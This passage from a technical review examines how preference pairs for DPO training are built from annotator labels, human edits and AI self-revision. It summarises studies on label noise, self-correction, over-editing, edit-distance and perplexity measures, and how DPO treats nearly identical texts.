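Suppose annotators compare emails that name a delivery day with emails that don't. The first kind is better, but annotators pick the wrong one 30% of the time, at random. A single pair then has a 30% chance of pointing the wrong way. With 25 such pairs, the chance that most of them do is under 2%. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the DPO loss on these pairs is lowest at a margin of

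$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The margin is 0.85 for $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Random errors weaken the preference the model learns, but the margin stays positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

Suppose most clients prefer short emails, but 60% of annotators pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. The best margin becomes −0.41, and the model learns to write longer emails. Ten thousand more labels from the same annotators would only make this outcome more certain.

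Whether a bias averages out can depend on how the developer collects the data. A judge that favours the first answer produces random errors if the order is random, because each text is equally likely to come first. Shuffling doesn't remove a length bias, because a text's length is the same in either position. Ghafouri and colleagues found that even inconsistent answers can be biased in one direction. Annotators who contradicted themselves more often also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points out of 100, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

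Edits contain both kinds of error. If different editors make different passages worse, these mistakes should largely cancel out over many pairs, but the effect of a house style that everyone in a firm follows will remain however many employees contribute edits.

### When consistency is only one person's taste

If one consultant supplies all the edits and removes the apology from every email, the data look almost free of noise, because no pair favours an apology. A colleague who always adds an apology would be just as consistent. Pooling their edits would make the data look very noisy, even though both were as careful as before. Such differences between editors are not visible in most production logs, because only one person edits each draft.

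Annotators can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In Kreutzer and colleagues' comparisons, the five students who remained after filtering had an average alpha of 0.73 with themselves when they saw a pair again, but only 0.39 with each other. One reason, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, is that annotators can interpret the same criterion differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent while measuring different things, and repeating the questions would not reveal the difference.

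A model can also label consistently without producing better training data. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had students, crowdworkers, a language model and one expert label what German restaurant reviews praised or criticised. On the harder version of the task, the model's labels matched across repeated runs 90% of the time, while the students' labels matched one another's only 50% of the time. Yet systems trained on the model's labels did about as well as those trained on the students'.

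The single expert's labels gave the best results in six of eight comparisons, even though there was no second expert to measure agreement with. Part of that lead may come from shared conventions, because the expert followed guidelines refined by the two people who labelled the test data. Similarly, the consultant's dislike of apologies is useful information if only she will use the trained assistant, but a bias if the whole firm will use it. To find out which of her preferences others share, the developer could have a second consultant edit some of her drafts independently, or ask her colleagues to compare the drafts with her edits without saying which is which.

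## How AI self-correction makes pairs, and how its revisions differ from people's

Having a second consultant edit the same drafts takes time and money, but a model can revise thousands of drafts on its own to make preference pairs.

### The critique-and-revise loop

Suppose a developer wants a pair from the note to Ms Okafor without involving the consultant. The model writes a draft that mentions "a slight delay". The developer's software then asks the model to criticise the draft against a written criterion, such as "an email about a deadline must name the day", and the model replies that the day is missing. The software next asks for a rewrite, and the model adds Thursday, the day given in the original prompt. The developer may check the rewrite, for example by having another model score it. The software then discards the critique and the extra instructions, and stores the original prompt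 with the rewrite as chosen and the draft as rejected.

The best-known early version is Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm, drew one at random for each revision, and made four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Scoring models trained on human judgements rated each further revision as more harmless but less helpful, so a revision can improve on the criterion in the prompt and get worse in other ways. The critiques that preceded the revisions were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models produced almost equally harmless revisions without them.

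Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a similar loop to improve answers at the time of use, without any training. One model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. In mathematics, its score rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%, because it found nothing wrong with 94% of the solutions.

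### Where the correction comes from

People use "self-correction" for three different procedures. In unaided self-correction, a model revises its own draft with no new information about the task. In assisted self-correction, the same model also sees outside evidence, such as a failed software test or a note from the consultant about the auditors. In the third procedure, a stronger model revises the draft, as GPT-4-turbo did for D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. Training a weaker model on these revisions transfers some of the stronger model's ability, so an improvement does not show that the weaker model could have corrected itself.

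Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some early successes in self-correction depended on the answer key. The experiments had used the key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without it, the score fell to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one round without the key cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%.

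Instructions can also add new information. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text containing a long list of concepts, and the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller explanation in the first prompt, the drafts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. This result is a good objection to using self-correction to answer questions, since a better prompt would do more, but it matters less for making pairs. A developer may want the model to name the day in every email about a deadline, even when users don't ask for it, and pairs can teach this if the criterion appears only in the critique step.

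*Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, 2026) shows that outside evidence can improve the revisions of even strong models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated English shopping text, Claude Opus 4.5 listed the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed only the listed errors. For German, the score on COMET-22, which compares a translation with a reference translation, rose only from 86.39 to 86.57. When Opus also had similar past translations from the company's archive, the score reached 89.93. The reference translations came from the same archive, so some of the gain may come from matching the company's usual wording. COMETKIWI, a score that needs no reference, rose by 1.84 for German but fell by 1.65 for Italian.

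### Which faults a model can recognise

A reviser has to notice a fault before fixing it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models struggled to locate mistakes in reasoning but could correct them when given their location. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating mistakes even when given the correct solution.

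Models may also overlook errors because the errors are in their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in a model's own answer or in a message from the user. Across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the success rate averaged 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Tsui attributes this to training examples that rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Adding "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap.

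Most of these errors were planted. When Tsui moved errors that models had made naturally into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. If so, asking a model to review its answer will find some careless mistakes but leave most errors caused by missing knowledge in the chosen text.

Newer models correct their own answers well when they can check them against the prompt. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT puzzles, which ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of logical conditions. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Unaided revision removed about 66% of the errors on average. The gains were smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 13.5% to 20.0%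 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.2% to 35.4%.

Models can also often recognise harmful content by reading it. In *Statutory AI* (2026), revising answers against general principles cut the share of harmful ones by at least 42 percentage points, according to two AI judges, and revising against legal rules cut it by at least 52. A model could similarly spot the missing Thursday in the note to Ms Okafor by rereading the prompt, but rereading would not reveal that the user had typed the wrong day.

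### Revisions that spoil a correct draft

Even a reviser that fixes many errors can do more harm than good. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models on three question sets. Always accepting the unaided revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and question set. The table gives some of the counts and the harmful share calculated from them. BoolQ has yes-or-no reading questions, and Corr2Cause has questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

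| Model and test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Harmful share of these changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 381 | 44 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 301 | 50 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 130 | 44 | 25% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 96 | 40 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 122 | 159 | 57% |

If $a$ is the share of drafts that are correct, $R$ the share of wrong drafts that revision fixes and $H$ the share of correct drafts that it spoils, accuracy changes by

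$$\Delta = (1-a)R - aH.$$

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its BoolQ answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and made only 5.4% of the correct ones wrong. Accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because 89% of the drafts were already correct. At the same rates, revision would have raised accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of the drafts had been correct.

This is a serious problem for DPO if the developer always marks the revision as chosen. The last column of the table then gives the share of mislabelled pairs among those where the answer changed between right and wrong. At 57%, training would favour wrong answers on balance. By the same calculation, the results from Stav and colleagues imply that at most 6% of such pairs would be mislabelled for SAT puzzles, compared with 35% to 47% for Humanity's Last Exam.

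The wording of the revision request also matters. Tianzhu Zhang tried five revision prompts with 11 models on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral one lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change turned more correct answers wrong than they fixed. Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, playing the word game Codenames, replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result.

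### Changing more than the repair needs

A revision can fix the fault and still change far too much. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. Half of the repairs required changing a single token, and none touched more than two lines. They then measured over-editing as

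$$E = d(M,C) - d(G,C),$$

where $C$ is the broken code, $G$ the known repair and $M$ the model's repair. The distance $d$ is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the longer version. If a 100-token function needs one new token and the model replaces 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

Repairs that passed the tests had an average excess of 0.195 across 50 combinations of leading models and settings. In one example, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to fix a bug that needed a one-line change. Among the 530 working repairs with the largest excess from five models, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% reworked how the function handled its data. Human auditors reviewed 100 large edits and judged 82% of the clear cases unnecessary and the rest valid alternative fixes.

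Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. A prompt can therefore reduce some of the over-editing. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model with DPO, using the smallest working repair as the chosen text and the largest as the rejected one. Its excess on new types of bug was 0.092, compared with 0.189 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only working code. But the DPO model lost 4.6 points on a general coding test.

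When a preference pair consists of buggy code and GPT-5.4's repair, the chosen text contains the fix and 60 new lines, and DPO trains the model to favour both. Someone who only wanted working code might not notice the effect of the extra lines until the model began adding checks everywhere.

### Filtering the revisions

Developers can discard bad revisions before training. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang (2025) replicated Constitutional AI with the small model Llama 3-8B but did not clean the revisions, many of which ended in repeated emojis. After SFT on these revisions and DPO on AI-judged pairs, attacks succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%, but the model sometimes repeated polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang blames the emojis but did not test this by training on cleaned data.

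*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cohere filters training data for its translation system. To make DPO pairs, the current model translates a text, a judge model marks the errors, and a third model fixes them. The last two steps repeat until no major error remains or they reach ten rounds. Cohere drops drafts in which the judge finds no errors. It also builds a separate set of examples to teach the system to post-edit. For these, it scores each draft and its revision with GEMBA-ESA, which uses a language model to grade translations, and keeps only revisions that score higher than the draft.

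The DPO stage raised the system's GEMBA-ESA score from 76.2 to 80.1. This gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training data came from AI judges and another AI judge graded the result. The finished system also beat Command A+, the general model Cohere built it from, by 7.1 points on a GEMBA test, but scored 0.4 points lower on an XCOMET test with different texts. A score filter rejects revisions that the judge scores low, so any bias in the judge carries over into the pairs.

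Revisions still need filtering after more than one round. Wang and Wu had seven models revise the German translations a second time, which lowered the score for five models, left it unchanged for one and raised it by 0.14 for another. Predicting which drafts need revision is also difficult. Tianzhu Zhang's predictor raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 86.0%, whereas revising every draft would have lowered it to 72.3%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every draft raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the predictor left it at 56.1%. A developer making training pairs can avoid the prediction by generating every revision and then checking it, though this takes more computing time.

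### People and models revising the same text

The clearest direct comparison of human and AI revisions comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after receiving an expert's comments. Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave three commercial models the same first drafts and comments. They measured the change in vocabulary with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use each word equally often and grows as the word frequencies move apart. The students' revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the meaning least of the three models, averaged 0.476, and GPT-5-mini's figure was nearly three times the students'.

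The models also made similar changes to every essay. Even when asked for minimal edits, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, whereas the students' use of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. Because these shifts appear in every revision, collecting more pairs would not average them out. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, also reversed one student's claim that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

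The students were revising their own work and may have been more attached to their wording than a consultant is to a model's. People who edit AI drafts sometimes make large changes. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI-written text to match their own style. Their edits averaged 77 characters, and some inserted or deleted as much as a paragraph.

No published study appears to have compared professionals' and models' revisions of the same AI-written business or medical drafts by length, share of text changed and faults addressed. There is partial evidence from translation, where *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) found that open models generally edited more heavily than GPT models and that most of the edits seemed to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. Such rephrasings were a minority of the human changes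 that Minder and colleagues counted, but the texts and measures differ too much for a fair comparison.

Human and AI revisions should differ most in the kinds of fault they fix when the human editor knows something the model does not. Clinicians, for example, add facts that were not in the scribe's input, and an unaided model could only guess at these. But the model can restore a symptom that the patient mentioned and the draft left out, an omission that a hurried clinician might miss.

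## What edits change, and how far they move a text from the model's own writing

Describing an edit requires measuring both how much of the wording changed and how probable the new wording is under the model that wrote the draft. Deleting a pleasantry leaves a text that the model could easily have written, but adding a fact from a phone call, even in three words, may produce one that the model would almost never write.

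### Counting the changes

Suppose the draft to Ms Okafor says "The report will come on Thursday after a slight delay." One consultant changes the ending to "after an audit delay". Another keeps every word but moves the day to the front, so that it reads "On Thursday the report will come after a slight delay." The usual measures of how far an edit moves a text treat these two edits very differently.

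| Measure | What it counts | "an audit delay" | "On Thursday" moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Words to insert, delete or replace | 2 | 4 |
| Jaccard overlap | Distinct words in both texts, divided by distinct words in either | 8/12 = 0.67 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Translation edit rate (TER) | Insertions, deletions, replacements and moved phrases, divided by the length of the corrected text | 2/10 = 20% | 1/10 = 10% |
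| Length change | Words gained or lost | 0 | 0 |

Edit distance can also count characters or tokens, so figures from different studies are often not comparable. These measures also differ in how closely they track the work an edit took. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, had four accountants each correct the same 200 model-written answers, given the correct information. Editing time had a correlation of 0.68 with character edit distance but only 0.42 with TER. A large edit distance may come from one quick paste. A measure based on file compression, which counts a copied passage as roughly one step, had a correlation of 0.81 with editing time when it took the reference information into account.

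By these measures, most edits at work are small. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians in the Davis trial of an AI scribe changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note. The median was 8.3% in family practice but 34.4% among ear, nose and throat specialists.

How much editors change also depends on the quality of the draft. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied professional translators' corrections of English-Sinhala machine translations. When Google Translate wrote the drafts, the average translation edit rate (TER) was 7.9% for news, 14.9% for Wikipedia and 25.0% for literature. It was 59.2% for a different set of texts translated by a weaker system.

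Whether edits make a text longer or shorter depends on the task. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians' final notes are modestly shorter than the drafts. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators corrected a model's clarified versions of citizens' contributions to public consultations, mostly by removing unnecessary content. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 14,461 edited chatbot answers from paid annotators. Coding answers grew by an average of 782 characters, probably because annotators added comments and handled special cases, while the average length of other kinds of answer changed by less than 100 characters.

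The HelpSteer3 annotators had to edit responses according to feedback that other annotators had written. Some followed their own opinion instead, and their versions were on average 122 characters shorter than the originals. When annotators redid the same tasks following the feedback, the answers grew by 33 characters. Wang and colleagues suspect the earlier edits were shorter partly because deleting is easier than writing. A busy consultant has the same incentive to delete, so shorter texts in an edit log may partly reflect convenience.

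### How probable the edited text is

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a response of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

Perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 100%, and 2 if it gave each token 50%. A low perplexity under the drafting model means the text resembles what that model writes, whether or not the text is good.

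Two edits that change the same number of words can produce different perplexities. Suppose the model assigned a probability of 0.9 to each of the ten words in its sentence to Ms Okafor, for a perplexity of 1.11. Changing "a slight delay" to either "an unexpected delay" or "an audit delay" replaces two words, and both edits score the same on all four measures in the table. But suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to "an", and then 0.6 to "unexpected" and only 0.001 to "audit". If the other words keep their 0.9, the perplexity is 1.54 after the first edit and 2.93 after the second. The second edited sentence is 600 times less probable than the first.

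An edit can also make the unchanged words after it less probable, because the model generated them as a continuation of its own wording. Total log-probability falls with each token, so deleting a pleasantry from an email can raise the total without making the remaining text any more probable under the model. Perplexity avoids this by averaging over tokens.

A text usually stays fairly probable under the model after a small edit. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, rely on this to teach models to solve problems they normally fail. A failed answer is a sample from the model, so a correction that keeps most of the answer's tokens should also keep most of its probability. They had another model make the smallest change that turned each failed answer into a correct one, then trained on the resulting pairs with a form of DPO that compares only the changed tokens.

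The distance between the training text and the model's own writing affected what the model could still do after training. When Deshmukh and colleagues replaced the minimal corrections with standard solutions written without reference to the model's attempt, its score on held-out problems fell from 0.916 to 0.744. The problems mostly had checkable answers, and the AI that made the corrections was told to change as little as possible. A consultant has no such instructions and may know things the model doesn't.

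People also edit words to which a model assigns high probability. Wijesiri and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to correct translations as the translators had. Where the model kept a word that a translator had changed, it assigned that word an average probability of 0.95, leaving 0.05 for all the alternatives, including the translator's choice. It assigned equally high probability to words that the translators had kept. This model did not write the drafts, but the result shows that a single-word correction can be improbable even under a model trained on thousands of similar corrections.

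### Editing, ranking and correcting one token at a time

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of perplexity after human editing. The team, mainly from the AI company StepFun, built a tool, also called onPanda, for correcting a model's answer while the model writes it. The annotator finds the first wrong token and either picks a replacement from the model's 20 most probable candidates or types one. The tool then deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the correction. The annotator repeats this until the answer is good enough to train on.

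Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary post-editing and with ranking four samples. Three annotators worked on 21 prompts asking for image descriptions. The researchers split the prompts into three groups and rotated the order of the methods so that each group went through every method once and no annotator saw the same prompt twice. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B generated all the drafts. The baseline was the model's average perplexity on four fresh answers per prompt, which was 1.171.

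| | Post-editing | Token-level correction | Ranking four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the final or top-ranked answer | 1.596 | 1.181 | 1.161 |
| Change from the baseline | +36.3% | +0.9% | −0.8% |
| Median time per prompt | 681 s | 330 s | 336 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 711 s | 516 s | 684 s |
| Prompts with an answer good enough for SFT | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Preference pairs per prompt | 0.95 | 7.43 | 6 |

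A perplexity of 1.171 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 85%, and 1.596 to about 63%. Over 200 tokens, that increase in perplexity would lower the total log-probability from about −32 to −94. The changes for the other two methods are too small to be meaningful, since perplexity varied by about 2.8% between fresh samples for the same prompt.

Post-editing raised perplexity much more than token-level correction, even though both methods let annotators write whatever they liked. One likely reason is that the model rewrites everything after a token-level correction, so the rest of the answer fits the new wording, whereas a post-editor keeps or rewrites the rest by hand. This also explains some of the time that token-level correction saved, because a mistake often recurs in an answer and a post-editor has to fix it each time.

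Ranking kept the text on-policy, but for 10 of the 21 prompts none of the four samples was good enough. The numbers of pairs differ less than they appear to, because ranking produces six pairs from four texts, and onPanda pairs successive versions of one answer, which share their opening words. Post-editing produced one pair per prompt, except for one draft that needed no changes.

The study is small, and the tool's makers ran it with their own company's annotators. GPT-5.5 preferred onPanda's answers in 66.7% of comparisons with the other two methods, but human judges preferred them to the post-edited answers in only 54.8% of pairs. The post-editors were working towards a standard for training data and may have rewritten more than a consultant would. The study does not report how many words they changed, so the 36.3% could come from a few very improbable words or from extensive rewriting.

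StepFun also uses onPanda in its own data production, where annotators have made about 388,000 token-level corrections in nearly 132,000 sessions. In the accepted answers, the model wrote 97.0% of the tokens, and annotators picked 2.1% from the model's candidates and typed the other 0.9%. Token-level correction works when errors are sparse, but its advantage shrinks when a draft needs many corrections. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether models trained on these corrections perform better.

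### What editors change

None of these measures shows what an edit was for. Adding "no" before "history of diabetes" changes one word but reverses a medical fact, while turning a paragraph into a list can change every line without affecting the content. So researchers also sort edits by type.

Chakrabarty and colleagues built the most detailed collection of edits to creative writing. Eight writers edited 200 machine-written paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers condensed the writers' 50 labels into seven categories, and 18 writers then used these to make 8,035 edits to paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-70B. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. The rest addressed overwrought prose, missing detail and inconsistent tenses.

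Most of these edits (74%) replaced text, while 18% mainly deleted it and 8% mainly added it. About 70% of the non-deletion edits preserved the meaning, according to an automatic similarity score, although Chakrabarty and colleagues caution that the cutoff is fuzzy. Text from the three models needed similar kinds of edits in similar proportions, so in this genre, edits to one model's text may also be informative about another's.

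The writers differed from one another more than the models did. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. All three objected to the phrase "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and one called it redundant. Two replaced it with different wording, and the third deleted it. In the three resulting preference pairs, the rejected text would contain the same phrase, but the preferred text would differ.

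Personal taste matters even more when people edit a text to sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, participants changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help", and some removed em dashes. Some edits made the text less grammatical but closer to the participant's style. The model may assign such edits a low probability even though the user wants them.

Translators both correct errors and change style. Wijesiri and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify 200 edited sentences from each of three kinds of text by the translator's main change.

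| Main change | News | Wikipedia | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as "screamed" corrected to "sobbed" | 7.5% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| Fluency, mainly grammar and punctuation | 68.0% | 33.0% | 20.5% |
| Style, such as a native word for a borrowed one | 19.0% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Complete retranslation with the same meaning | 5.5% | 7.0% | 8.5% |

By their count, 49.5% of the literary post-edits were purely stylistic (the last two rows combined). Three native speakers checked 100 of the literary labels, and all three agreed with GPT-5.2 on 73. Their corrections changed no category's share by more than three percentage points. The translators were allowed to go beyond fixing errors, so stricter instructions would probably have produced fewer stylistic edits.

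The same study gives a reason to doubt that developers should remove stylistic edits as noise. After SFT on the literary post-edits, Gemma's own corrections moved translations further from the translators' versions. On Wikipedia, its corrections helped, even though the share of stylistic edits was almost the same. Removing the stylistic edits and retranslations from the literary data also worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Wijesiri and colleagues suspect the problem is that translators handled similar phrases inconsistently. They did not test DPO.

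Jeong and colleagues classify clinicians' edits by how a developer should use them. They first group all changes made for the same reason, however many words are involved. They then ask whether an edit changes the clinical content, whether the model's input supports that change, and whether other clinicians would want it too. Clinical edits can correct an error, restore an omission, condense the text, make it more or less specific, or change how confident it sounds. Correcting a drug dose that the model misread would be useful to everyone, while expanding an abbreviation may please only one doctor. Edit distance would rank the second change above the first if it involved more letters.

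### Relating distance to improvement

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine distance with a measure of quality. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1},$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's lead according to a reward model, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. A high value means that much of the difference between the texts is an improvement. If the texts also differ in tone, length and layout, the denominator grows and the value falls.

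Suppose an edited email differs from its draft by 12 tokens, with a log-probability gap of 20 and a reward lead of 0.02. The pair's DCRM is 0.005/33, or about 0.00015. Two independently sampled emails might differ by 150 tokens, with a log-probability gap of 10 and a reward lead of 0.03. Their DCRM is about 0.00005, so the edited pair scores about three times as high despite its smaller reward lead.

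Huang and Goyal calculated DCRM for several common kinds of preference data and trained three small models on them with DPO. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, pairs of its own samples had an average edit distance of 434 tokens and a log-probability gap of 120. Pairs with one answer from Gemma 2 and one from Mistral had an edit distance of 542 and a gap of 228. A reward model chose the better answer in both cases. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 14.2% to 22.8% with its own samples and to 20.0% with the Gemma-Mistral pairs.

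In a third dataset, Gemma's answer was always the chosen one, even though the reward model scored Mistral's higher about 30% of the time. This dataset had the lowest DCRM, and the win rate fell to 10.3%. Training on edits uses a similar fixed rule, in which the edited version is always the chosen one.

Across the trained models, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. Reward lead alone had a correlation of 0.43, and the two distances had correlations of −0.51 and −0.55. Closeness alone was not enough, since LLaMA-2's win rate was 22.4% when the researchers selected pairs of its answers by DCRM, but 14.8% when they selected similar answers and ignored reward.

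All the responses in these experiments came from models, so the correlation may not hold for human edits. DCRM also captures only improvements that the reward model can detect. Adding the reason for a delay is one of the consultant's most useful edits, but a reward model without information about the auditors may not score the edited text any higher, in which case DCRM will be close to zero.

The table below collects the available measurements for different ways of making preference pairs. The studies used different texts, models and units, so their results cannot be ranked directly. An empty cell means the studies discussed here give no figure.

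| Source of the text or pair | Difference in wording | Change in length | Log-probability gap | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' edits of AI-drafted notes | Median 9.0% of words (Taylor and colleagues) | Modestly shorter (Guo and colleagues) | | |
| Translators' edits of Google Translate output | TER of 7.9% to 25.0% (Wijesiri and colleagues) | | | |
| Paid annotators' edits | | +10% (Wang and colleagues) | | +36.3% (Yang and colleagues) |
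| Token-level corrections | | | | +0.9% (Yang and colleagues) |
| Best of four samples, ranked by people | | | | −0.8% (Yang and colleagues) |
| AI-judged pairs of the trained model's own samples | 434 tokens (Huang and Goyal) | | 120 (Huang and Goyal) | |
| AI-judged pairs from two other models | 542 tokens (Huang and Goyal) | | 228 (Huang and Goyal) | |
| AI revisions of student essays | Vocabulary changed more than in the students' own revisions (Abdulhai and colleagues) | | | |

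## What DPO does with two nearly identical texts

When an editor changes only a few words, the rest of the chosen and rejected texts is the same. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is too. Let $\rho_t(y)$ be the part that comes from token $t$, and suppose the two texts first differ at token $k$. The gap in the DPO loss is then

$$\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) = \sum_{t \ge k} \rho_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \ge k} \rho_t(y_l).$$

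The log-probabilities of the tokens before token $k$ cancel exactly, because both texts have the same tokens there after the same context. If the consultant changes "a slight delay" to "an audit delay" in "The report will come on Thursday after a slight delay", the log-probabilities of the first seven words cancel. The word "delay" is in both versions, but its log-probabilities do not cancel, because the words before it differ. DPO makes "delay" more likely after "an audit" and less likely after "a slight", although the consultant had no objection to the word. If she instead moves "On Thursday" to the front, the texts differ from the first word and nothing cancels.

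DPO also gives the words an editor changed the same weight as the words that follow them. Its gradient has the same coefficient for every token in a response, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

### One changed word

Suppose two emails differ only in their last token. The reference model gives the chosen token a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.7. A preference probability of 0.9 requires a margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the log-ratios must differ by about 22 nats (units of natural logarithm). The chosen token can contribute at most $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.6$ nats, because its probability can't exceed 1. At least 20.4 nats must therefore come from the rejected token, whose probability would fall from 0.7 to about one in a billion.

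Long before that, the model would have learned everything useful in the edit. If the chosen token is at 99% and the rejected one at 0.5%, the margin is only 0.65. The factor that scales the gradient is then 0.34, down from 0.5 at the start, so DPO still pushes the two tokens apart with about two-thirds of its initial force. A larger $\beta$ reduces the problem. With $\beta = 0.5$, the gap needs to be only 4.4 nats, which the model reaches when the rejected token is at about 4%.

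For two emails that a model wrote independently, DPO can reach the same gap with much smaller changes per token. If each email has 100 tokens, a gap of 22 nats spread evenly over all 200 is 0.11 nats per token. The probability of a typical chosen token would rise from 0.80 to 0.89, and that of a typical rejected token would fall from 0.80 to 0.72. In practice some tokens' probabilities move much more than others, but none has to fall close to zero.

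Crowd comparisons usually pair two separately generated answers, though these can still share many words if they come from the same model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that pairs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own answers shared 39% of their distinct tokens on average, nearly as much as its drafts shared with GPT-4-turbo's revisions of them (43%). Answers from different models shared 18%. Shared words that appear in different places do not cancel in the DPO loss as a shared opening does.

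### When the chosen text becomes less likely

Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts, it can fall while the chosen text becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They test for it by checking whether the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower than before training. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

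Displacement would not happen in the one-word example if the model had a separate adjustable score for every token in every context. A DPO step would then raise the chosen token's score, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the others alone, so the chosen token could only become more likely. In a real model, all the scores depend on the same weights. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one small training step does:

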